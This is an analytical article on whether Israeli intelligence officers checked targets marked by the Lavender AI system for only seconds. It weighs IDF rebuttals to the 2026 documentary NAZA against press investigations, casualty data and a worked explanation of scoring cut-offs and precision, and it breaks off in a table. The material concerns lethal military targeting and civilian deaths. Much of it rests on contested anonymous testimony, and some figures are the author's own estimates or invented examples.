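The IDF gave its most detailed defence in autumn 2026, in response to *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film features anonymous interviews with 24 people presented as soldiers of Unit 8200 and won the Special Jury Prize at the Venice Film Festival.

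In its first reply, on 11 September, the IDF rejected the allegations and said that only human personnel select targets and approve strikes. It said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served in the IDF, and that some had spoken about strategy far above the level of a junior soldier. It added that any soldier who witnesses a violation of the law, including those interviewed for the film, must report it.

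Three days later, the IDF posted a separate denial on X of the film's most widely reported claim, that commanders had approved a strike expected to kill about 500 civilians. *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports that the IDF said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that number. The denial addresses what happened without mentioning what the rules require, and a single document showing such an approval would disprove it.

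The army's spokesman, Effie Defrin, asked the filmmakers to show IDF representatives the whole film so the army could answer each allegation. According to i24NEWS's *IDF Spokesperson rejects allegations in 'NAZA' film, calls for full screening* (2026), the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told the Military Advocate General to examine legal measures over the film and the people involved in making it. He also ordered an investigation into whether anyone had leaked classified material. The IDF has a fair complaint that it cannot test anonymous testimony, but its leak investigation gives serving soldiers a strong reason to stay anonymous.

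On 24 September an unnamed military official described the targeting process to Ariel Oseran, a correspondent for the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS. The official divided it into seven stages.

1. Intelligence analysis: analysts gather material from a variety of sources and compare it.
2. Intelligence verification: a second intelligence officer, who did not do the analysis, checks the material and rules on whether it should go forward as a target.
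3. Operational planning: military staff from outside intelligence choose the munitions, the timing and the effect they want.
4. Legal review: independent military legal advisers assess whether the plan is lawful. They can impose conditions or return it to the planners.
5. Command decision: operational commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, then approve, restrict or reject the strike.
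6. Real-time assessment: the military checks additional surveillance or intelligence shortly before the strike, and can rework or cancel it.
7. Post-strike review: a unit that took no part in the earlier stages assesses the outcome and reports on it.

The official said the people in the film all worked in the first stage and had no access to the other stages. An analyst might see a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the air force bombed on that basis. But before the strike, planners could have narrowed the target or changed the weapon or the time, or residents could have left after a warning. "Analysts don't sit at his table," the official said of the commander. The official also thought an interviewee who described fixed numbers of permitted deaths had probably confused them with the thresholds for requiring higher-level approval.

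This is a serious objection to testimony about how many civilians the army expected to kill, because someone who sees an early estimate may never learn what the commander saw. It is a weaker objection to the 20-second claim, because B. was describing his own work, which was part of identifying targets. Abraham reported in 2024 that B. worked in a target operation room, and the official's remark was about the interviewees in the film.

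Among the later stages, only the second has the stated purpose of verifying the intelligence behind a target. The planners, lawyers and commander can stop an attack for many reasons, but the official did not say that any of them rechecks the evidence that a man belongs to Hamas. New intelligence in the sixth stage might reveal a mistake, though the official did not say that the military looks for one there. Whether the process caught mistaken identifications in October 2023 therefore depended largely on what the verifying officer did with each name, which the IDF has not described in detail.

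The pace of the bombing does not rule out a real second check. The IDF struck an average of 429 targets a day in the first 35 days. Spending half an hour verifying each one would have taken about 215 hours a day, or 27 officers on eight-hour shifts, and the IDF's targeting directorate alone had hundreds of people. The true workload would have been larger, because officers must also have examined targets that the air force never struck. Still, a shortage of staff would not by itself explain a check of a few seconds.

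Ynetnews' *'The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes'* provides some separate support for the division of labour in the third stage. It is an interview with an air force colonel who helped run an underground centre that plans strikes and matches bombs to targets. However, he was speaking about high-value targets, and the 20-second check was for junior militants.

The Israeli military's formal rebuttal followed on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026) listed its seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

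1. IDF directives distinguish between militants and uninvolved civilians, and forbid soldiers to direct strikes at civilians intentionally.
2. The IDF never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that number.
3. AI has never independently selected a target. Authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide.
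4. The directives never gave automatic authorisation to endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
5. Lavender is a database that assists analysts and does not hold targets approved for attack.
6. An evacuation warning does not permit troops to disregard the civilians who remain in an area.
7. The IDF assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led it to review hundreds of incidents.

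The IDF accused the filmmakers of leaving out most of the people involved in targeting. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the IDF listed the staff who plan how to reduce civilian harm, the legal advisers who review proposed strikes and the commanders who approve or reject them. The IDF also softened its description of the witnesses. In September it had said that nobody could verify whether they had served, and an official later placed all of them in the first stage. The IDF now wrote that they "usually" referred only to initial stages, which allows for some who knew more.

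The IDF also objected that the film cited no military directives or records from the time and gave no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it described, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). Those are real weaknesses in a film that makes such grave accusations. The IDF's own account has a similar gap, since it described its procedure without publishing the file of even one junior militant who had passed through all seven stages. The IDF had not obtained a copy of the film, and relied on press reports, the filmmakers' statements and a representative who attended a public screening.

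Another defender, Zehavi, who claims particular expertise in the subject, argued in *The truth about 'Naza,' or collateral damage* that the filmmakers had wholly misinterpreted the army's careful efforts to prevent civilian casualties as cruelty. The IDF made the same point, noting that international law requires an estimate of civilian harm before an attack. The existence of an estimate counts against the idea that the army was indifferent to civilian deaths, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimate was or how many deaths a commander accepted after reading it.

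The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported, citing military sources, that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles after launch because civilians unexpectedly appeared near the target. The IDF also acknowledged that mistakes are more likely when people have less time to understand a battlefield, and gave the example of the chaotic rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024. The newspaper repeated its earlier report that the IDF sometimes sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, which is never meant to lead to automatic approval. This is close to the official explanation of thresholds, although "acceptable" suggests more than a rule about which rank must sign off.

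On 19 October the IDF updated its June 2024 paper, which now ends with a list of questions and answers. There the IDF repeats that an analyst must assess the available intelligence before anyone can propose a target to a commander. The questions and answers do not cover how long that assessment takes.

### Which claims the IDF denied

In its official statements, the Israeli military denies some of what the six officers said in April 2024, describes other parts differently, and does not address several specific claims.

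| Reported claim | Official answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated people by how likely they were to be militants | The IDF uses no AI that predicts whether a person is a terrorist | Denied, in the present tense |
| B. spent about 20 seconds on each target | None | Unanswered |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | Analysts must verify that each target meets the legal definition | Contrary to the rules; unanswered as a practice |
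| The army told officers to treat Lavender's choice much like an order | A listing cannot be the sole basis for a target; the IDF was "currently unaware" of units that relied on one | Contrary to the rules; not ruled out as a practice |
| The army approved Lavender's lists after a sample was 90% accurate | None | Unanswered |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives | Redescribed; no figure given |
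| "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man came home | None | Unanswered |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Thresholds determine who must approve a strike | Redescribed; denied as an automatic permission |
| The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander | Never, if the attack sought only a single commander | Denied, with a condition |
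| Software estimated who was at home from evacuation rates | Reliance on such rates was occasional | Partly conceded |
| The army used unguided bombs on junior targets | Such bombs are standard and can be precise | Redescribed |
| The army stopped checking whether junior targets had died | The IDF assesses the results of its strikes | Denied in general terms |

The IDF most often denies that AI independently selects targets. This denial is consistent with the account of B., who said he personally approved each name but added nothing, and it does not establish how carefully the person approving a target checked it. The IDF had reason to make the denial, because it was also responding to press reports and a film that it understood to be accusing it of handing decisions to a machine.

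### What the rules required and what officers did

The IDF has answered this question almost entirely by describing its rules. It says that analysts "must" examine targets independently, that the procedure "requires" a second approval, and that binding directives forbid automatic authorisation. If this is accurate, a seconds-long check of only the target's sex was never official policy, and an officer who worked that way could have faced discipline. But the rules do not show whether officers followed them in October 2023. The six officers said that the army itself had given sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and the IDF has never said whether anyone issued such an instruction.

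The IDF has said outright that no strike expected to kill 500 civilians took place, but it has made no comparable statement that an analyst examined the underlying intelligence on every junior militant the air force bombed. In its October rebuttal, it also admitted that mistakes had occurred in complex operations and said that suspected violations could lead to disciplinary measures or criminal investigations, according to The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. It did not say whether it had ever investigated an officer for approving a target too quickly.

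In its statements of 2024 and January 2025, the IDF did not say how long analysts spent on a target, how often the second officer rejected their work, or how often analysts overrode a suggestion from the software. These figures would help to test the official account, but press accounts of the 2026 rebuttal do not include them either. The IDF may have good security reasons for withholding some of them, since Hamas could learn from details of how the army confirms an identity. An average review time for the autumn of 2023 seems less useful to an enemy, though.

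The few published figures for how long approval takes come from outside the official statements and cover more than the identity check. JNS's *The IDF’s meticulous targeting of Hamas in Gaza*, a December 2023 defence of the process, said the whole process takes anywhere from minutes to an hour. It also said that the air force independently confirms each target and that the pilot verifies it again by sight. That visual check can show whether civilians are standing near a house, but not whether a man inside belongs to Hamas.

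At the other extreme, Israel National News relayed a report that a later strike on a member of Islamic Jihad had taken more than a day to approve. The request went through the chief of staff and Israel's political leaders and reached the head of US Central Command, although a security source said Israel had only been updating the Americans. According to the same report, a division commander alone would have authorised such a strike in the past.

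## What has later evidence confirmed, disputed or left unknown?

Since April 2024, other witnesses have said that the IDF used Lavender to rate people in Gaza and attacked some of them with little or no further checking. B. is still the only source for the 20-second figure. The main later estimate is that analysts spent between three minutes and five hours vetting such recommendations. Most of the other new evidence concerns how many civilians the army was prepared to kill, not how carefully officers identified their targets.

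### How long analysts took

The Washington Post published the longer estimate in December 2024, drawing on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's intelligence software. It reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in a "target factory" early in the war, and that many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender. The newspaper said this vetting could take "anywhere from three minutes to five hours".

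The newspaper did not say who supplied this range or how it varied by type of target. Checking a suspected tunnel may have taken hours, and checking a suspected foot soldier a few minutes. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check, but both figures could describe the same routine. B. may have counted only the time he spent listening to a voice, while the newspaper's source may have included opening the file and recording the result. They may also have worked in different units, or one of them may have misjudged the time.

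If all 300 soldiers had worked eight-hour shifts and only vetted names, they could have checked the list of 37,000 in less than a day at three minutes each, the low end of the range. At five hours each, the high end, they would have needed 77 days. The army therefore had enough people to spend several minutes checking everyone Lavender marked, but not enough to spend five hours on each person in the first weeks of the war.

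The Post also reported that before the war analysts had to support a Lavender prediction with two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people said that the requirement fell to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza Division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That person thought it acceptable to halve the work in a war, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

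This is the strongest later support for the 2024 testimony about what officers checked, because it comes from a newspaper outside Abraham's partnership. It also suggests the practice was less uniform than Abraham's sources described. They said the male-only check was the standard requirement for suspected junior militants, whereas the newspaper's sources said it applied at certain times. If analysts still had to find one supporting piece of intelligence at other times, they probably needed more than 20 seconds.

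The same officer described another check that does not appear in the 2024 accounts. The IDF obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not explain, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate. But a match established only the man's identity, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed he was still an active member of Hamas.

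Analysts who wanted to look further could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it. The IDF told the Post that its tools had made a "human-led process" more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Neither statement addresses the reported change from two pieces of intelligence to one.

### Whether Lavender rated people

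The IDF denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scored each person's likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas's files.

Israeli officers had discussed such methods in public before the war. Colonel Yoav's lecture at Tel Aviv University described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. According to the newspaper, a Unit 8200 commander said in a talk there, probably the same lecture, that data science had helped the IDF hit 450 targets in the 2021 campaign. In his 2021 book, Yossi Sariel proposed "target banks" holding the names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects. He also expected that within five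 years technology would replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialised in foreign languages.

Together, the lecture, the book and the three later witnesses make it very likely that the IDF had software for rating people when the war began. The military's denial is in the present tense, so it may not cover that period, or it may depend on a narrow meaning of "predict". None of this evidence shows how long anyone spent on a name after the software rated it.

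### Civilian deaths per strike

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, provides evidence mainly about the rules for bombing. Reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and dozens of victims of the strikes. They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each air strike.

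The order supports the account of the two officers who had told Abraham that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior target. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, gave the Post a figure of about 15. The order also fits the IDF's explanation that such numbers determine who may approve a strike.

Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor that supplied data for the Times investigation and published a summary of it, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Its figures help show the scale of the bombing but not how officers identified the targets. The investigation's closest testimony to the 20-second claim came from three officers, who said some units treated anyone listed on Lavender as a confirmed militant. The officers did not say how long a check took.

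A second Times investigation, in April 2025, covered other AI tools, including one that analysed phone calls to estimate where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was. The IDF already knew who he was, so the case provides no evidence about how quickly officers confirmed the identity of junior militants.

An officer gave the Post new details on how his unit estimated civilian harm. The unit received orders to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a computer program. The program counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided the total by the number of people believed to live in the district. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed switched-off phones and children without phones. Abraham's sources had described a similar calculation based on evacuation rates.

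### The database of dead militants

In August 2025 the same three outlets that had published the Lavender accounts reported on a classified database of militants. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, it listed 47,653 people whom Military Intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said the list came from the groups' captured documents. By May 2025 the army had recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so if all the others were civilians, they made up 83% of the dead.

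*How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) presents five objections to this calculation, taken from an analysis by Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor.

- The health ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas.
- The database leaves out members of the political wings, whom the calculation then treats as civilians.
- It leaves out fighters from smaller armed groups.
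- It misses recruits who joined during the war and died before the IDF obtained documents naming them.
- It records only the dead whom the IDF could identify by name.

The last four objections are all reasons the database may undercount militants. +972 Magazine had already reported that the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database excluded unidentified operatives, political figures and fighters who were not official members. The magazine treated the political figures as civilians under international law. It also cited studies suggesting that the health ministry had missed many deaths, which could raise the civilian share again.

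The size of the undercount therefore matters more than whether there was one. Israel's earlier claim of two civilians killed for each militant is right only if about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead were militants, which would mean the database missed nearly as many as it recorded. The one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave in 2024 would mean it missed almost twice as many as it recorded.

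The army's first statement to +972 Magazine and Local Call did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" the statement and called the figures incorrect. It confirmed that the database existed but did not publish an alternative count.

None of this measures how accurately the army identified its targets. If it had identified every militant correctly and killed five civilians along with each one, civilians would still have made up 83% of the dead. The figure is consistent with the permissive limits on civilian deaths that officers described, but it combines deaths accepted under those limits with any caused by mistaken identity.

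Abraham's sources said in 2024 that the army had stopped checking whether junior targets had died. An official security source told the magazine that the army relied at the start of the war on commanders' reports of how many militants they had killed, but later changed how it counted. By May 2025 the army was attaching specific intelligence to each death it considered certain, and most of the dead on the list were junior. The army may have skipped the check on individual strikes in 2023 and identified many of the dead afterwards.

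### What the interviewees in NAZA describe

For the film *NAZA*, its directors interviewed 24 soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv over three years. Most of the soldiers were intelligence officers, according to the directors' account in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). The Guardian produced the film and released it free online on 7 December 2026.

*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026, Reuters) reports that several interviewees described an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones to find targets. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an air strike. *NAZA*, a review in The Film Verdict, adds that if a phone's signals consistently came from one apartment, officers presumed that the target lived there. These accounts describe how officers located a man, but not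 how they had concluded that he was a militant.

One interviewee listened to two young sisters to find out when their father, a suspected Hamas operative, would be at home. The strike killed the girls and the rest of the family, and he then learned that the father had not been there, according to a review in the film magazine Screen Daily. Another recalls hundreds of cases in which he heard a family's ordinary life, such as a television or a crying baby, before he cleared the bombing. These men may have listened to a household for much longer than 20 seconds, but they were establishing who was at home, which is compatible with a very short check of why someone had become a target.

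None of the Reuters report, the reviews or the directors' article gives a time for checking a name. The directors' main argument concerns what the army knew rather than careless checking. Abraham told Screen Daily that the important killings were not mistakes, because the army had carried them out "with full knowledge" of the civilians it would kill.

The interview mentions a "15% error rate" that the film presents as acceptable to the army. It is unclear what counts as an error. The number appears just after descriptions of strikes on the wrong house and on homes where the target was absent, so it may cover either of those mistakes, wrongly identified militants, or all three. Abraham's sources said in 2024 that Lavender had been right about 90% of a sample, which implies an error rate of 10%. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict, since the army could have measured one rate and tolerated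 a higher one. But the 15% figure cannot be used as a second measurement of Lavender's accuracy.

### How the Guardian checked the testimony

The Guardian says it compared the interviews with leaked classified documents, investigations into individual strikes and accounts from other confidential sources, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). The newspaper said the team spoke to more than 100 sources, in a statement covered by Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026). The directors told Screen Daily that they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals".

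These are sound methods, and the documents could be especially valuable because they do not depend on anyone's memory. But speaking to 100 people does not mean that all of them confirmed each claim. The i24NEWS report does not link the documents to any particular statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the documents cover how officers checked names.

An unnamed military official complained to i24NEWS in September that the filmmakers had not put their allegations to the IDF before publication. If that is correct, they missed a chance to learn which details the army would dispute. O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, also for HonestReporting, accuses the directors of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, and of making an unsupported claim that Israeli intelligence made cases at the International Criminal Court disappear. Neither charge concerns the checking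 of targets, but selective editing would be a reason for caution about the rest of the film.

The Guardian and the IDF also disagree about what the interviewees could have known. The military says they worked mainly on early intelligence gathering. The Guardian replies that some took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes. It also said it was false to describe the 24 interviewees as junior officers, according to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response").

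Some other descriptions of the interviewees fit the Guardian's account better, and others fit the IDF's. In the synopsis for La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), they are people who "designed and operated" the systems. Screen Daily's reviewer describes them as people who supplied intelligence or technical expertise to those who ordered the strikes, which is closer to the IDF's account. The officer who gave clearance to bomb seems to support the Guardian's. But an intelligence officer can "clear" a strike by confirming that a target is at home, and a commander may still have to order it.

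The 24 could easily include people from several stages, and the IDF's October rebuttal did not rule that out. The most useful witness for the 20-second claim would be an officer who carried out the second check and could say what it involved. In the statements that i24NEWS and Arab News reported, the Guardian did not say whether it had interviewed such an officer.

In October, Netanyahu demanded a criminal investigation of the military personnel who appear in the film, according to IBTimes UK's *Netanyahu Wants Soldiers Prosecuted After They Spoke About Alleged 'Industrial-Scale' Killings* (2026). His demand is in tension with the IDF's earlier objection that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served, because investigators could hardly charge them with leaking secrets if they had never served.

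### Whether the witnesses are different people

Abraham wrote the April 2024 article, co-directed *NAZA*, and shared the byline on *Revealed*, the Guardian's article on the casualty database (Graham-Harrison and Abraham, 2025). The directors say they published some of the interviewees' testimony almost immediately, in investigative reports for +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. The Film Verdict says the film is based on those outlets' investigations from 2023 to 2025, and Screen Daily's reviewer found that most of its revelations had already appeared there.

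Some of the six officers from April 2024 are therefore probably among the 24, but nobody has said how many. Even if all six are, the film has 18 other witnesses. One interviewee says it is better to leave the identification of targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". B. told Abraham almost the same thing in 2024. The speaker may be B., or the view may have been common among officers who used the system, so the remark may not be independent support for B.'s account.

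A journalist who works with the same sources for years can test their accounts against one another, but can also carry a mistaken assumption from one project to the next. Abraham did not rely only on critics of the war. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he divides his sources into whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything the army did was justified. The second group has little reason to invent misconduct, though its members might exaggerate their own part in events.

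The Washington Post and New York Times investigations offer more independent support because other reporters and editors produced them. Their anonymous sources could still include people who had already spoken to Abraham or who were repeating parts of his article. The Post credits +972 Magazine with first reporting Lavender's existence and scoring system. Abraham's article had also listed, from Sariel's book, most of the factors that the Post's sources said could raise a person's score. But those sources described the facial recognition and the corroboration rule in detail that Abraham had not published, so that part of their account probably came from their own knowledge.

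| Claim of April 2024 | Sources then | Later evidence | Official answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target | B. alone | The Washington Post gives three minutes to five hours | None |
| Officers checked only that a junior target was male | An unstated number, including B. | One person told The Washington Post that this applied "at certain times" | Contrary to the rules |
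| The army treated Lavender's choices much like orders | An unstated number | Three officers told the Times that some units did; one told The Washington Post of attacks without corroboration | "Currently unaware" of such cases |
| Lavender was right about 90% of a sample | An unstated number | *NAZA* mentions a tolerated error rate of 15%, with no clear definition | None |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior target | Two | Kingsley reports an order allowing up to 20 | The numbers determine who must approve |

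### How both accounts could be true

The first possibility is that B. made a quick check and somebody else made a better one later. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, argue that the software is used only at a very preliminary stage, according to Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article for the international law blog Opinio Juris. They say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. An officer in B.'s position might never have seen this later review.

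The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that Abraham's own article described a collateral damage check after identification. Both sides therefore agree that there was another step after B.'s, but they do not agree that anyone rechecked whether a junior target was a militant.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, prefers a different explanation. He suggests that the IDF describes what the software was designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. In his view, officers under pressure came to use a tool meant for organising intelligence to confirm targets. If he is right, the rules were in place, but some officers did not follow them and gave targets only a 20-second check.

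Elliott's main evidence is the pace of the bombing. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that Southern Command had at most 50 lawyers, and Elliott assumes that about ten of them were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had roughly 17 minutes per target, which he thinks is too little for a sustained and careful review. But the number of lawyers on duty is a guess, and Elliott accepts that officers had probably validated some of the targets before the war.

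Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment below the article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every file, and often cannot provide one in a large war. He had taken part in thousands of such reviews and said they had sometimes prevented civilian deaths. He also criticised Elliott for relying on anonymous sources without enough caution. Elliott replied that many targets in the first week could not have been urgent, since Israel had no troops in Gaza to protect. Even if Elliott is right about the lawyers, their workload is only indirect evidence about the intelligence officers who confirmed targets' identities.

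The later testimony best fits a third explanation, that practice differed between units and changed over time. Some analysts may have spent hours on a recommendation and found supporting intelligence, while others relied on Lavender and a man's voice. This would explain the wide range the Post reported, its sources' phrases "in some cases" and "at certain times", and the IDF's statement that it did not know of units that skipped the required work. B.'s account could then be accurate for his own operation room but not for the army as a whole.

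### Which records would decide

As of December 2026 the IDF had not said how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools, i24NEWS reported. The IDF had also not published how many civilians and combatants died in the strikes the film describes. An override rate would help, but a low one could mean either that the software was accurate or that officers accepted whatever it recommended. Investigators would also need to know why officers rejected recommendations.

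Computer logs would be the most direct evidence. If the software recorded when an officer opened a name and when he approved it, the entries for October and November 2023 would show how long the checks took in each unit and whether officers opened the intelligence behind each prediction. A short time in the log would not be conclusive by itself, because the officer might already have read about the man in another program.

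The second approval should have left a record too. The files of junior militants whose homes the air force bombed would show whether another intelligence officer approved the identification, and what evidence that officer had besides Lavender. A random sample of files would be better than files chosen by either side. If most contained separate intelligence and a second approval that gave reasons, the 20 seconds B. reported would matter much less.

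Orders and procedures from the first weeks of the war could settle whether the short check was official policy. The most important are the targeting procedure in force on 7 October, any instruction that reduced the required corroboration from two pieces of intelligence to one, and the approval to adopt Lavender's lists, which the six officers said was given about two weeks later. If no such approval exists, the practice was more likely a failure of discipline in particular units.

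The army could also compare the names that Lavender marked in 2023 with the 47,653 names it later took from captured documents, and could publish only the number of matches, not the names. A large overlap would suggest that the system had mostly found real members, although the documents may omit new recruits and may contain mistakes.

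## What errors could a check of a few seconds catch?

An officer who listened for a few seconds could tell if Lavender had marked a woman, whom the army assumed could not be a militant, but not if it had marked a man who was a civilian. The number of errors caught therefore depended on how many of the wrongly marked people were women, and nobody has published that number.

### How software scores people

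Nobody outside the IDF has publicly examined Lavender, and the IDF denies using AI to predict who is a militant. But the officers' descriptions match a common kind of machine learning. Developers start with labelled examples, which in this case would be people whom intelligence staff already consider militants. They also choose features, measurable facts such as whom a person calls or how often he changes his phone. The software calculates which features are more common among the examples than among other people, and uses them to score everyone. Somebody then picks a cut-off score, and the software marks everyone above it.

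According to Abraham's sources, Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Yossi Sariel's book, which does not mention Lavender, describes a similar machine with "hundreds and thousands" of features. Sariel writes that people choose the features at first, but the machine later finds more by itself. An officer could not easily work out why a score built from that many features was high.

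The computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. The developers have a list of some confirmed militants and treat everybody else as unknown. Because they have no list of confirmed civilians, they cannot simply count how many civilians the software marks by mistake. Instead, people have to investigate a sample of the marked names, as intelligence staff reportedly did for Lavender.

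In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) uses the term "proxy features" for facts that tend to go together with membership of an armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant is one such fact, but it does not make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is a reliable proxy in a war between regular armies. Militants in Gaza often don't wear one, so software has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90% chance of being a militant. With nine features the chance might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%.

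A score of 80 may mean only that a person resembles the known militants more than somebody who scores 70, not that there is an 80% chance the person is a militant. To turn scores into probabilities, staff would have to check how often people with each score were militants, and none of Abraham's sources describes the army doing that.

### Loose labels and lower cut-offs

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on these examples would tend to give high scores to other people who communicate like rescue workers or officials. A stricter cut-off might not remove them, because they could score as high as fighters.

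Elliott gives a cruder hypothetical example, a model that selects males of fighting age who are connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. That would describe a great many civilians in a territory that Hamas governed. A later check for sex would add nothing, since the model had already selected only males.

A lower cut-off makes the list longer and usually less accurate, because the people added resemble the known militants less than those already listed do. The table's numbers are invented, except for the total of 37,000, which B. gave as the list's peak.

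| Group | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original cut-off | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Added by a lower cut-off | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

Precision is the share of marked people who are militants. In this example it falls by 14 percentage points overall, but four in ten of the new names an officer had to check would be civilians. B. described both a lowered threshold and a broader definition of an operative, and either could have had this effect.

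An army might accept a lower cut-off to find more militants. In Wolf's hypothetical system, 99% of people who show every feature are militants, but only half of all militants show every feature. A commander who insisted on a perfect match would mark very few civilians but miss half of the militants. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many more civilians to put at risk to find the other half.

### What the 90% figure covers

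If 90% precision held for all 37,000 people, 33,300 of them were militants and 3,700 were not. Sampling error alone makes the 3,700 uncertain. If the army's sample of several hundred names contained 300, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

The definition of a correct answer matters more. Abraham writes that the other 10% were known not to be members of Hamas's military wing, but he also says the sample measured each person's "affiliation with Hamas", which is a broader category. If the staff who checked the sample defined affiliation as loosely as the team that trained the software, they could have counted a ministry employee as a correct identification. Fewer than 90% of the people in the sample would then have been fighters, even if the checkers made no mistakes.

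The 90% figure also applies only to the score cut-off the army used for its sample, which is unknown. If the sample came from a short list of high scorers, any longer list was probably less accurate. If it came from the longest list the army used, 90% may be about right for the whole war, or too low for the days when the cut-off was higher.

The war also changed how the people rated by the software behaved. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) recounts that Israel ordered the population out of parts of northern Gaza on 13 October 2023. Almost everyone in the territory eventually had to move. Frequent changes of address and phone, two of the warning signs in Sariel's book, became ordinary for civilians. A system that still treated these changes as suspicious would have marked more civilians than before at the same cut-off. Developers could correct for this by retraining the software or giving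 those features less weight, but it is not known whether they did.

The bombing could have had a similar effect. If the army struck the highest-scoring people first, the remaining names would have been less certain than the original sample. Sylvia warns in RUSI's July 2024 commentary that a model's errors repeat, and can get worse, when nobody feeds the results of strikes back into it. According to Abraham's sources, the army had stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants, so it lacked the information that would have shown a decline.

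### What rejecting every woman achieves

Out of every 100 people marked at 90% precision, 90 are militants and 10 are not. Let *f* be the share of those 10 who are women. If the army was right that the armed groups have no female members, an officer who rejects every woman removes 10*f* people from the list, none of them militants. Precision then becomes 100 × 90/(100 − 10*f*) percent. The table applies this formula to a list of 37,000 people and assumes that officers can always tell men's voices from women's.

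| Share of mistakes who are women (*f*) | Women removed | Civilian men still marked | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,700 | 90.0% |
| 0.1 | 370 | 3,330 | 90.9% |
| 0.2 | 740 | 2,960 | 91.8% |
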